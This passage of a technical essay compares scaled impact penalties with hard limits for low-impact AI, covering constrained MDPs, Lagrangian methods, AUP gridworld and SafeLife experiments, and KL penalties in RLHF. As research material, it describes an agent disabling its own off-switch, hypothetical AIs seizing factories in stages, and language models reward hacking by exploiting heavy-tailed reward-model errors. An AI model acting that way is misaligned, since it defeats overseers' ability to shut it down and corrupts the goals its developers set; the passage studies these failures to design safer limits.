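But the exception can also make an AI abandon a good job halfway. Suppose it has ten fence panels to paint, and each adds 0.1 utility and a penalty of 0.05. Painting all ten scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the AI starts work. After six panels, stopping scores 0.6 because there is no penalty, while finishing still scores 0.5. The AI therefore stops after five or six panels, which is at least a mistake on the cautious side. Turner offered a proof that his AI would judge a plan the same way before and during the plan, but the proof doesn't cover the case in which only inaction remains and the past penalties disappear.

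*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) identifies a different inconsistency. Turner's penalty depends on how well the AI could pursue various goals if it chose its later actions as well as possible. The AI can therefore restrict its own future choices so that its later actions look less impactful on this measure. Armstrong concluded that the cause was the optimisation over the AI's possible future behaviour, not the baseline, which resets at every step. Keeping a record of past penalties doesn't fix this, because the recorded penalties would be too low. A hard limit that uses the same measure has the same problem.

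### What a hard limit has to remember

If each new plan is allowed an impact of up to R, an AI that makes ten plans can have a total impact of up to 10R. To keep the total within R, it has to subtract the impact it has already had from R and use the remainder as the limit for its next plan.

The left-or-right example shows why the AI can't do this without a memory. With an every-outcome limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. But the situation looks the same after each move left, so an agent without a memory that goes left with any positive probability might do so six times in a row. Its only safe policy is to go right immediately and earn nothing. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only one more number, the remaining budget, to do as well as an agent that remembers its entire history.

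In another version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. An agent that tracks its budget can keep going left until it has actually caused 5 units of damage, so it always earns at least 5 points and often more.

A hard limit with a memory also handles Turner's examples without a special rule for stopping. If each press of the button has an impact of 1 and R is 5, the AI stops after five presses, however unlucky it has been. If painting each fence panel has an impact of 1 and R is 10, the AI paints all ten.

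With a probability limit, the AI also has to keep track of risk. If it takes an independent 1% chance of catastrophe every day, a catastrophe is about 97% likely within a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the average daily risk has to be about 0.003%. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* therefore lets the agent's choices depend on information about the past as well as on the current situation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* adds a number to the state for the same purpose, which turns the probability limit into an expected limit. An ordinary expected limit is easier to compute because it doesn't need this extra memory, but it allows the wide variation in damage described above.

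### Renewing the allowance

An AI with a single allowance for its whole life eventually has to stop working, so designers of a long-running system would probably renew the allowance from time to time. Turner's 2018 proposal cancels past penalties at the end of each *epoch*, a long planning period (his example is 100 years).

Within a period, the AI gains nothing by dividing a large change into small steps. On Turner's measure, the penalties for the steps add up to at least the penalty for the whole change, just as a detour is never shorter than the direct route. But if the allowance is renewed between steps, the AI can make a change of any size one step at a time.

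Suppose the factory AI has already improved the machinery and has a hard impact limit of 2 per year. Seizing all the other factories would have an impact of 3, so it can't do that in one year. But it can seize half of them one year and half the next, with an impact of 1.5 each time, and it will do so for any gain in utility. A scaled penalty with R = 2 would prevent both seizures here, because each would add only 0.05 utility and carry a penalty of 0.75. The AI would still press Turner's button again after every renewal, since the utility from each press exceeds its penalty.

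To keep the total impact over n periods below that of the smallest catastrophe, c, a designer has to set the hard limit for each period below c/n. If c is ten times the impact of the work needed in each period, the AI can work for at most nine periods. This is probably too strict for many tasks, because ten years of running a factory well don't add up to a catastrophe. A designer could instead inspect the results before each renewal. If the AI had seized half the factories, the inspection would reveal this before the AI could take the rest. Inspection works less well if the harm appears only after several renewals.

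The end of an epoch also creates an incentive to delay. Turner lists postponing impact until the epoch is over as one way an AI could get around his penalty. He also acknowledges that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end approaches, so the AI might wait until then to do something drastic. An endless epoch wouldn't solve this, because the long-term impact of his reference action, making one paperclip, would probably shrink to zero. His rules would then penalize every action by more than any utility could offset, and the AI would do nothing.

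## Which rule is easier to compute?

In his reply to Hobson, TurnTrout mentioned "computational" reasons against constraints but didn't say what they were. The most likely reason is that an AI that builds its plans step by step can often use ordinary planning methods unchanged with a scaled penalty. With a hard limit, it must also keep track of how much impact it is still allowed. The scaled penalty's advantage is smaller over some kinds of hard limit than others.

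### Choosing from a list

If the designer has a list of plans and has already set R, the two rules take the same effort. With either, the AI goes through the list once, scores each plan and keeps the best.

The hard limit is easier to compute if the goal is to find which plan the AI would choose at every R. Its procedure sorts the n plans by impact and keeps each one that has more utility than all the plans before it. TurnTrout estimates that this "probably" takes O(n log n) steps. The post's procedure for the scaled penalty takes O(n²) steps, because it searches all the remaining plans to find each switch from one chosen plan to the next. For a million plans, that is about 20 million steps for the hard limit and a trillion for the scaled penalty.

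The slower running time comes from the procedure, not from the scaled penalty itself. The plans that a scaled penalty selects are the corners of the concave envelope, which standard convex-hull algorithms also find in O(n log n) steps. After sorting the plans by impact, the designer adds them one at a time and drops any earlier plan that now falls on or below the line between its neighbours. She adds each plan once and drops it at most once, so sorting takes most of the time.

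### Planning one step at a time

An AI that acts in the world rarely has a ready-made list of plans to compare. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ plans to choose from. *Dynamic programming* avoids checking them all by working backwards. The AI first finds the best last action for each situation it might be in, then the best second-to-last action given those answers, and so on. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) describes this method, called backward induction, as a simple way to find an optimal policy when there are no constraints. With 1,000 possible situations at each step and predictable outcomes, the method takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 comparisons.

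Suppose an AI makes one change to a factory in the morning and another in the afternoon:

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | impact 1, utility 0.2 | impact 3, utility 0.5 |
| Afternoon | impact 1, utility 0.2 | impact 3, utility 0.4 |

Under a scaled penalty with R = 8, each unit of impact lowers the score by 0.125. In the morning, the large change scores 0.125 and the small one 0.075, so the large one is better. In the afternoon, the large change scores 0.025 and the small one 0.075, so the small one is better. This holds whatever the AI did in the morning, so the AI can choose for each half of the day separately.

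A hard limit of 4 leads to the same plan, but the AI can't choose its afternoon action first. If it made a small change in the morning, it has 3 left and should make the large change, but if it made a large change, it has 1 left and can make only the small one. It has to work out both cases and compare the totals, 0.6 and 0.7. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives the general reason, which is that the agent can't choose the best actions for different situations independently because the description of the situation doesn't include the resources used.

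As in the left-or-right example, the AI can solve this by tracking its remaining allowance. If it distinguishes 1,000 levels of allowance, the 200,000 comparisons become 200 million, which is still easy for a computer. But the impacts may not fit neatly into such levels. If every step is a yes-or-no choice with its own irregular amount of impact, the number of possible totals can double at each step. This is the *knapsack problem*, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. It is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

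Under a scaled penalty, the knapsack problem becomes trivial because the AI no longer has to find the best way to fill a given allowance. It takes every item whose utility exceeds its impact divided by R. However, it may miss the combination it would have chosen under the hard limit.

### When the penalty doesn't add up

A scaled penalty has this advantage only if utility and impact are both sums over steps. Turner and colleagues apply their penalty at each step, so it meets this condition. Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion of measuring impact by the largest change in any outcome's probability doesn't, because it applies to the whole plan. The steeper penalty I²/R doesn't either, because two steps with an impact of 1 each would have a total penalty of 2/R if calculated separately and 4/R if calculated together.

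Utility that levels off, the best answer to Hobson's objection, causes the same difficulty. With utility x/(x + 10), making five paperclips in the morning adds 0.33 and making five more in the afternoon adds only 0.17, so the AI has to remember how many it has made. Under a hard limit, if outcomes are certain, the designer can use the raw count as the utility because only the order of the plans matters. Each rule then has to track one extra number, the paperclips made so far for the scaled penalty and the allowance left for the hard limit, so the scaled penalty loses most of its computational advantage.

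### The hard limit that is easy to compute

When outcomes are uncertain, the easiest hard limit to compute is the expected limit, which applies to average impact. In a constrained Markov decision process, a variable for each situation and action records how often the agent expects to be in that situation and take that action. Average utility and average impact are both weighted sums of these frequencies. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) characterises the frequencies that an agent can achieve, which turns the problem into a *linear programme*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time, and the impact limit adds only one constraint.

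The road-safety example shows what such a programme looks like. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of doing nothing, redesigning the junctions and confining everyone to their homes. They can't be negative and must add up to 1. The AI maximises

0.3p₁ + p₂, subject to 4p₁ + 10p₂ ≤ 4.

The solution is p₀ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, the gamble that made expected limits look unsafe in the previous section. More generally, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show under some technical conditions that the linear programme gives the true optimum and that a randomised policy reaches it. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single impact limit, the AI therefore needs to randomise between two actions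 in at most one situation, but one of those actions may be catastrophic.

### What it costs to forbid gambling

A designer who wants a predictable AI can require a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same circumstances. In the road-safety example, each probability must then be 0 or 1, and the AI redesigns the junctions. Finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is easy with three plans but much harder in general. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that the problem is NP-hard, because one special case is finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, convert such problems to mixed integer programmes, which are linear programmes with some whole-number variables. Software for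 these often works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to finish quickly.

Under an expected limit, keeping track of the allowance isn't enough to make dynamic programming work. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the AI faces a rainy or a sunny day, and the AI's average impact must stay within 4. It could have an impact of 4 on both kinds of day, or 8 on sunny days and none on rainy ones. The best action on a sunny day therefore depends on what the AI would have done if it had rained. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* identifies this dependence between decisions as the reason a single backward pass fails.

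The paper avoids this difficulty with an algorithm that computes the least impact the AI needs for a given utility, instead of the most utility it can get within the limit. The algorithm passes a utility target to each possible next situation, and rounds the targets to keep their number manageable. Rounding can slightly reduce utility, but it never lets the AI exceed the limit. The algorithm finds a policy as close to the best as the designer wants, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required.

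This works for expected limits and for limits on each possible outcome, but not for probability limits, which allow a small chance of exceeding R.

| Rule | Best policy | Nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled penalty, with utility and impact that add up | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Expected limit, gambling allowed | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Expected limit, deterministic policy | NP-hard | polynomial time |
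| Every-outcome limit, deterministic policy | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Probability limit, deterministic policy | NP-hard | no efficient method in general |

Finding even one policy that satisfies a probability limit can be NP-hard. A low-impact AI avoids this problem because the null plan has zero impact and always satisfies the impact limit, but finding a useful plan may still be hard.

More recent results add to the list of hard cases. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with limits on subprocesses, it is NP-hard to get within certain fixed margins of the best stationary policy (one whose choices depend only on the current situation). This holds even for problems that end within four steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers an agent that is unsure how its environment works and prepares for the worst of several models.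 Finding a nearly optimal policy can then be NP-hard even without constraints, so a scaled penalty doesn't guarantee an easy problem. If the uncertainty about each action is separate from the rest, dynamic programming works for a single combined reward, but the problem remains NP-hard with several robust constraints.

### Searching for the right scaling factor

Researchers often solve a problem with a hard limit by solving a series of problems with scaled penalties. The method uses Everett's multipliers, from the earlier discussion of skipped plans. The designer sets the hard limit R, and the computer searches for a scaling factor λ, the penalty per unit of impact, that makes the AI respect that limit. Here λ no longer equals 1/R.

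The loop has four steps:

1. Find the plan with the highest u − λI.
2. Measure its impact.
3. Raise λ if the impact is above R, and lower it if the impact is below R.
4. Repeat with the new λ.

The new λ is λ + η(I − R), or zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size. Each round is an ordinary planning problem because a fixed-weight penalty can be merged with the reward at every step into a single new reward, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out.

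For any λ, the highest possible value of u − λ(I − R) is at least as high as the best utility within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible, and the *duality gap* is the difference between that lowest bound and the best utility within the limit. The method gives the right value when the gap is zero. Paternain and his co-authors prove in their main theorem that this happens if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. A low-impact AI meets Slater's condition whenever R is positive, because doing nothing has no impact.

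The proof depends on allowing randomised policies. In the road-safety example with a limit of 4, the bound is lowest at λ = 0.1, where doing nothing and confining everyone both give 0.4 and redesigning the junctions gives 0.3. This bound of 0.4 equals the expected utility of the gamble. If the AI has to pick one plan for certain, the best permitted utility is 0.3, which is 0.1 below the bound.

### Why the loop may not settle

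A zero gap gives the right utility but doesn't necessarily lead to a usable plan. In the factory example, let the limit be 2, start at λ = 0.1 and use a step size of 0.02:

| Round | λ | Good plan, u − λI | Catastrophe, u − λI | Choice | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Good plan | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Good plan | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.72 | Good plan | 0.04 |
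| 4 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.78 | Catastrophe | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.72 | Good plan | 0.04 |

From then on, the AI alternates between improving the machinery and seizing the other factories. Its average impact is 2, as the designer asked. A fixed λ between 0.05 and 0.8 would have made the AI choose the good plan every time, but the loop keeps lowering λ while any allowance is unused, until λ reaches the value at which the catastrophic plan becomes attractive.

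*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a patrolling agent that moves between a base and two sites. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every move achieves this, but no fixed set of weights singles out the right behaviour. If the reward for visiting a site is below the reward for the base, the agent spends half its time at the base and can't spend a third of it at each site. If the reward for one site is the highest, the agent stays there for ever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy ties, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

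They solve this by adjusting the weights while the agent works, not only during training. They train one policy that can respond to any weights, and the weights then record which requirements the agent has neglected. Under conditions that include Slater's, the agent meets its requirements on average over time with probability one. This guarantee suits patrols, where an agent can make up for a missed visit, but an AI that has confined a city's residents to their homes can't compensate by doing nothing for a while.

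Many algorithms save time by adjusting λ and the policy together instead of solving each scaled problem completely, but the policy then lags behind λ. In one run of the patrol example, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the weight on a site passed the critical value after about 382,000 trials, but the agent changed its behaviour only after about 390,000.

If the designer needs a single plan, she can search for λ by repeated halving and keep the smallest value she finds whose plan stays within the limit. Twenty rounds are enough to locate a λ between 0 and 1 to within a millionth. In the planning problem, each round takes 200,000 comparisons, so the search takes 4 million, far fewer than the 200 million needed to track a thousand levels of allowance. The search gives her the good plan in the factory example, but only the null plan in the road-safety example, because no λ selects the junctions.

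*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* also treats λ as the multiplier on an implied constraint, and suggests that designers can use it to communicate constraints to the AI. This reading helps when some λ selects the plan they want. But the right λ also depends on how the environment responds to the AI's actions, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note. Designers may not know this in advance, though they can still state a limit of 4. Paternain and his co-authors also think constraints are often much simpler to specify than weights.

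### Charging only for impact above the limit

An *exact penalty* is a compromise between the two rules. The AI pays nothing for impact up to R and a steep price for anything beyond it:

u − s × max(0, I − R),

where s is the slope. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and every forbidden plan exceeds R by at least ε, a slope above 1/ε enforces the limit completely. A forbidden plan then loses more than 1 and scores below 0, while doing nothing scores at least 0. The permitted plans pay no penalty, so the AI ranks them by utility alone, as it would under a hard limit.

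In the road-safety example with R = 4, the lockdown exceeds the limit by 6, so any slope above 1/6 excludes it. The AI then redesigns the junctions, which it never did under an ordinary scaled penalty.

If plans can exceed the limit R by arbitrarily small amounts, no slope is certain to exclude them all. But a plan that beats doing nothing can't exceed R by more than 1/s, because its penalty would then be greater than its utility. With a slope of 100, the overshoot is at most 0.01, and the designer can set R slightly lower to allow for it. With unbounded utility, no slope is safe, because Hobson's objection applies to exact penalties too.

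Exact penalties also help with uncertain outcomes if the penalty applies to the overshoot in each possible outcome, not just to an average impact above the limit. The expected overshoot is then at most 1/s. With R = 4 and s = 100, the chance of an impact of 10 or more is at most 1/600, whereas a limit of 4 on expected impact allowed a 40% chance.

However, the exact penalty loses the convenience that made scaling attractive. Whether the afternoon's change is penalized depends on how much of the allowance the AI used in the morning, so the AI again has to track the total. A penalty combines easily with the reward only if it is the same for every unit of impact, and that constant rate is also why an ordinary scaled penalty makes the AI skip some good plans.

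### A penalty method with a guarantee

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, April 2026) analyses a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. The agent tries to explore as widely as possible, measured by the entropy of the situations and actions it visits, while respecting a constraint such as a limit on average cost. This goal isn't a sum of rewards from individual steps, so ordinary dynamic programming wouldn't work even without the constraint.

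A squared penalty is gentler than an exact one near the limit, where it subtracts almost nothing for a tiny violation. If an agent gains 0.1 utility from each extra unit of impact, it will exceed the limit by 0.1/(2β), where β is the weight on the squared violation. A larger β reduces the overshoot but doesn't remove it. The paper therefore sets β inversely proportional to the error the designer will accept.

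This method has a guarantee for the final policy, whereas the loop that alternated between the good plan and the catastrophe had one only for an average over many rounds. In expectation, the final policy is close to the best one and violates the constraint by at most a small amount. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, smooth objectives and constraints, a sufficiently well-behaved way of representing policies, and a zero duality gap, but it doesn't require Slater's condition.

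The number of trial runs needed for the guarantee grows with the sixth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies the trials by about 64. Wolf and colleagues expect that this estimate is too pessimistic and that better techniques could lower it. In their grid-world experiment, the main drawback of setting β too high was slower training, which took about 2,200 rounds at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100. Once β was large enough to enforce the constraint, raising it further had little effect on the final result.

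The main reservation about using this constraint for a low-impact AI is that it applies to how often the agent visits situations and takes actions. A limit on impact in this form would therefore limit only expected impact, and would permit the same gambles.

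## What have experiments with penalties and limits found?

Researchers have tested scaled penalties in small games, compared fixed penalties with enforced limits in ordinary machine learning, and studied both in the training of language models. None of these experiments gave an AI a plan like Hobson's, with an enormous impact and an even larger utility, so they are only indirect evidence about his objection. They are better evidence about how hard it is to find a good scaling factor and what happens when the measured utility is wrong.

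### Penalties in gridworlds

Turner's *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalizes an agent for changes in its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner and colleagues tested it in five gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a small grid for at most 20 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the games and for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt in the fifth. The researchers took 2 points off the agent's score if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction.

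An agent with no impact penalty caused the side effect in three of the five games: it pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. With λ = 0.67, an AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game got the best possible outcome in all five. Its penalty used 30 randomly generated other goals, though in a separate test as few as five goals were enough.

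The researchers varied λ for a second AUP agent, which learned by trial and error. In the crate game, the side effect came back when λ was small. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal square in any game. Reaching it ends the game, so the agent loses all ability to pursue the other goals, and the move has a scaled impact of exactly 1. The reward after the penalty is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, as expected from the built-in limit for bounded utility.

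These results support lowering λ gradually until the agent does something useful. But the agent gained very little from the side effects in the crate and person games. Its reward shrinks by 0.4% for each step of delay, so even a safe route that took 19 steps longer would achieve over 92% of the utility of a destructive one. Such a small difference favours a scaled penalty.

The off-switch game is harder because the agent can reach the goal, and earn any reward, only by disabling the switch. The planning agent let itself be switched off. The trial-and-error agent disabled the switch unless λ was above 1, and at those values it no longer reached the goal in any game.

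Its measure of impact was at fault because it compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. In the researchers' simplified example, where the only other goal is to stay switched on, this comparison gives a difference of 1. Comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown would give 250 at the same discount rate. A hard limit on the same measure would also fail, since any limit loose enough to let the agent reach a goal would let it disable the switch.

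As in the factory example, the penalty's effect also depends on the size of the reward. If the goal had been worth 1,000 instead of 1, an agent with λ = 0.67 would have behaved like the original agent with λ = 0.00067. The experiments therefore show that the penalty can work when the designer knows how large the reward can get, which is not known in Hobson's example.

### Penalties in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and the agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking up to it. SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

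The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, so only the penalty could give the agent a reason to protect them. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of the game with how they would have developed without the agent. The penalty used a single other goal, which the researchers generated automatically from random exploration. They raised λ gradually to its default of 0.1.

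The table compares the AUP agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

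The researchers tuned their settings only on the first task, so a designer may be able to reuse a scaling factor on similar tasks. They also tried final values of λ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on that task. At 0.1, the default, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half of its side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and at 1 and 5 it stopped moving. The upper end of the useful range was therefore less than ten times the default, and the lower end is unknown because the researchers tried no final value below 0.1.

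The same settings on the same task gave 28% of the side effects in the main comparison and just over half in this one. Turner and colleagues note that results depended on which levels the game happened to generate. They also tested the agents mostly on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew.

The more important limitation for a low-impact AI is that side effects remained in every task. Cutting the damage to green cells by 72% is useful, but a designer who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs to know that the agent will never choose one.

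Subtracting a penalty can't raise the highest reward available, so the 111% figure means that the unpenalized agent must have failed to find the best policy. The researchers suspect that the penalty helped the penalized agent learn by pointing it towards useful behaviour early on. A planner that could already find the best plan wouldn't get this benefit, and would have to give up some reward whenever that plan caused side effects.

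Small actions in SafeLife can have large and unpredictable effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* warns that an agent in such an environment may either do nothing or be too weakly restrained. The AUP agent avoided both problems, but it had only a rough, learned estimate of its effect on one other goal. An agent that predicted more of its effects might therefore do nothing at the same penalty weight λ.

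Neither AUP paper tested a hard limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a recent descendant of AUP that adjusts λ while the agent works, and reports violation rates close to the target that the user sets. This target amounts to a limit on the average violation rate, not on any single action.

### Fixed penalties against enforced limits

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to keep agents within set limits during and after training. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed a benchmark for this in 2019, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a more recent comparison from ordinary machine learning, Ramirez and colleagues trained a model to sort examples into two classes while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude,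 then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training until the limit holds.

None of the 20 fixed penalties came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The average was 54% or lower with the 14 smallest penalties and 75% or higher with the six largest. The model classified 84% of examples correctly with the enforced limit and 74% with the closest penalty that met the requirement.

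This supports the claim that designers can hit a stated limit more easily than they can find the right penalty. However, the test demanded unusual precision. A low-impact AI doesn't have to use its whole allowance, so a designer could accept any penalty that leads to a good plan and no catastrophe. Six of the 20 penalties met that looser standard, though with lower accuracy. Ramirez and his co-authors acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have found one that hit the target.

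A second test measured how much training it takes to find a suitable penalty. The task was to train a neural network that used only half of its possible connections. The search took seven complete training runs, while the Lagrangian method can reach the target in one. Each run with an enforced limit took 8.30 minutes instead of 8.17, an increase of under 2%.

The experiments also included the curved example from the discussion of skipped plans, where a scaled penalty selects only the two extreme options. The plain Lagrangian loop never settles on this example. A damped version, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, found the correct option at every limit tested. This confirms experimentally that an enforced limit can reach options that no fixed penalty selects.

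As in the factory example, the method may exceed the limit while it adjusts the weight. This is harmless when training a classifier, but an AI whose mistakes are irreversible would have to train in a reliable simulation. Ramirez and his co-authors add that a model can meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, which is also a problem with penalties.

### Divergence in language-model training

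Developers of language models use a rule that looks like a scaled penalty. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving the language model too far from where it started.

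The usual distance is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives. Training maximizes the measured reward minus β times this divergence, so β has the same role as λ. Developers sometimes adjust β to keep the divergence near a target, which is closer to a hard limit.

Divergence measures how far a model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's, rather than how much the model affects the world. A harmful answer adds nothing to the divergence if the starting model gave it just as often, while a harmless but unusual answer can add a lot. RLHF experiments therefore test hard limits and scaled penalties with a poor measure of impact, but they still provide evidence about how both work when the goal contains errors.

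### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a divergence penalty can fail completely if the measured reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extremely high values falls more slowly than exponentially. The model can then reach an arbitrarily high average measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

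To see how, suppose the starting model gives answers with a measured reward above t with a probability of 1/t³, and that these scores are errors. The new model gives such answers with a probability of 10/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to its average measured reward whatever t is, but the divergence shrinks as t grows:

| Measured reward of the extreme answers | Old probability | New probability | KL divergence |
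|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| Above a million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| Above a billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 |

No value of β prevents this, because the model can always move to more extreme answers that incur a smaller penalty. Any hard limit on divergence above zero fails for the same reason. Like expected impact, KL divergence is an average, so a tiny chance of something extreme hardly affects it.

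Kwa and colleagues also consider a model that, under a fixed cap, can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once the measured reward is large, the model gains most by lowering quality so that it can exploit more extreme errors within the cap. They think its answers would probably end up no better than the starting model's, but they don't prove this.

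The result changes if the measured reward is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much rarer. A limit on divergence then also limits how far the average reward can rise. If the errors in the reward are also independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can improve true quality without bound. Kwa and his co-authors doubt that real errors are independent, because other researchers have seen quality fall as training continues.

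To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text with each, and used one to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If the chat model gave the best result 1% of the time, the divergence would be 13.35 and the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. (They print 0.026, but their own scores give 0.019.)

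The easy exploit was therefore not available in this case. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a more capable system might find extreme answers that it missed. The same concern applies to a capable planner, since a better search makes rare errors in the utility easier to reach.

### Heavier tails and a stricter measure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the theory by deliberately making a reward heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for up to 1,500 steps using a small reward model, and checked its answers with a stronger reward model not used in training. In some runs they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the answers in the same order but exaggerates the differences between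 their rewards. At the eighth power, rewards of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561.

With a KL penalty and exaggerated rewards, the training reward generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. The researchers held β at 1 and the order of the answers stayed the same, so the size of the rewards made the difference, as the theory of scaled penalties predicts.

They then replaced KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes making a very rare answer common much more heavily. In the example with extreme answers, the order-2 version gives 11.5, 18.4 and 25.3 for the three rows, so the penalty rises where KL divergence falls. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score was much more stable and usually rose before levelling off. As the order goes to infinity, a cap on Rényi divergence becomes a limit on how many times more likely any single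 answer can become, much like a limit on every possible outcome.

Part of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty, because Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence and β stayed at 1. The reward was artificial, and the judge was another reward model. Still, Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap on Rényi divergence limits the gain in measured reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whereas Kwa and colleagues prove that a cap on KL divergence does not. For KL penalties, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) still lists guarantees under heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

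### Rewards that level off

Bounding the reward is another remedy, for the same reason that bounded utility helped with uncertain outcomes. Kwa and his co-authors point out that the bound has to apply to each answer's reward before averaging. If developers bound only the average, the model can bring it close to the maximum with a few extreme answers, and training then favors staying near the starting model over improving.

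In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards on a two-billion-parameter model. Raising the weight on KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the measured reward but improved the answers, as judged by another language model. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect.

Their preferred method takes the difference between each answer's score and the score of an answer from the starting model, and passes it through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An answer with the same score gets 0.5, one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, and another 5 points add less than 0.007. This closely matches Armstrong and Levinstein's condition that a satisfactory plan should already score near the maximum.

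The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on a standard benchmark, after adjusting for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| S-shaped curve | 70.8% |

A bound on the score isn't enough if the bound rises. With the clipped score, the ceiling rises with the running average as the model finds higher-scoring answers. This probably explains why clipping failed, although the researchers didn't isolate the cause.

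Rescaling helped in this experiment, although it didn't in Hobson's example. Dividing the reward by 20 changes the best policy in the same way as multiplying the penalty weight β by 20, and a stronger penalty improved the answers.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of their curve's benefit to more stable training. Very large rewards make it hard for the *critic*, the part of the system that predicts future reward, to learn. The benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic. A planner that compares finished plans wouldn't get this stability, but the curve would still reduce what it gains from pursuing extreme scores.

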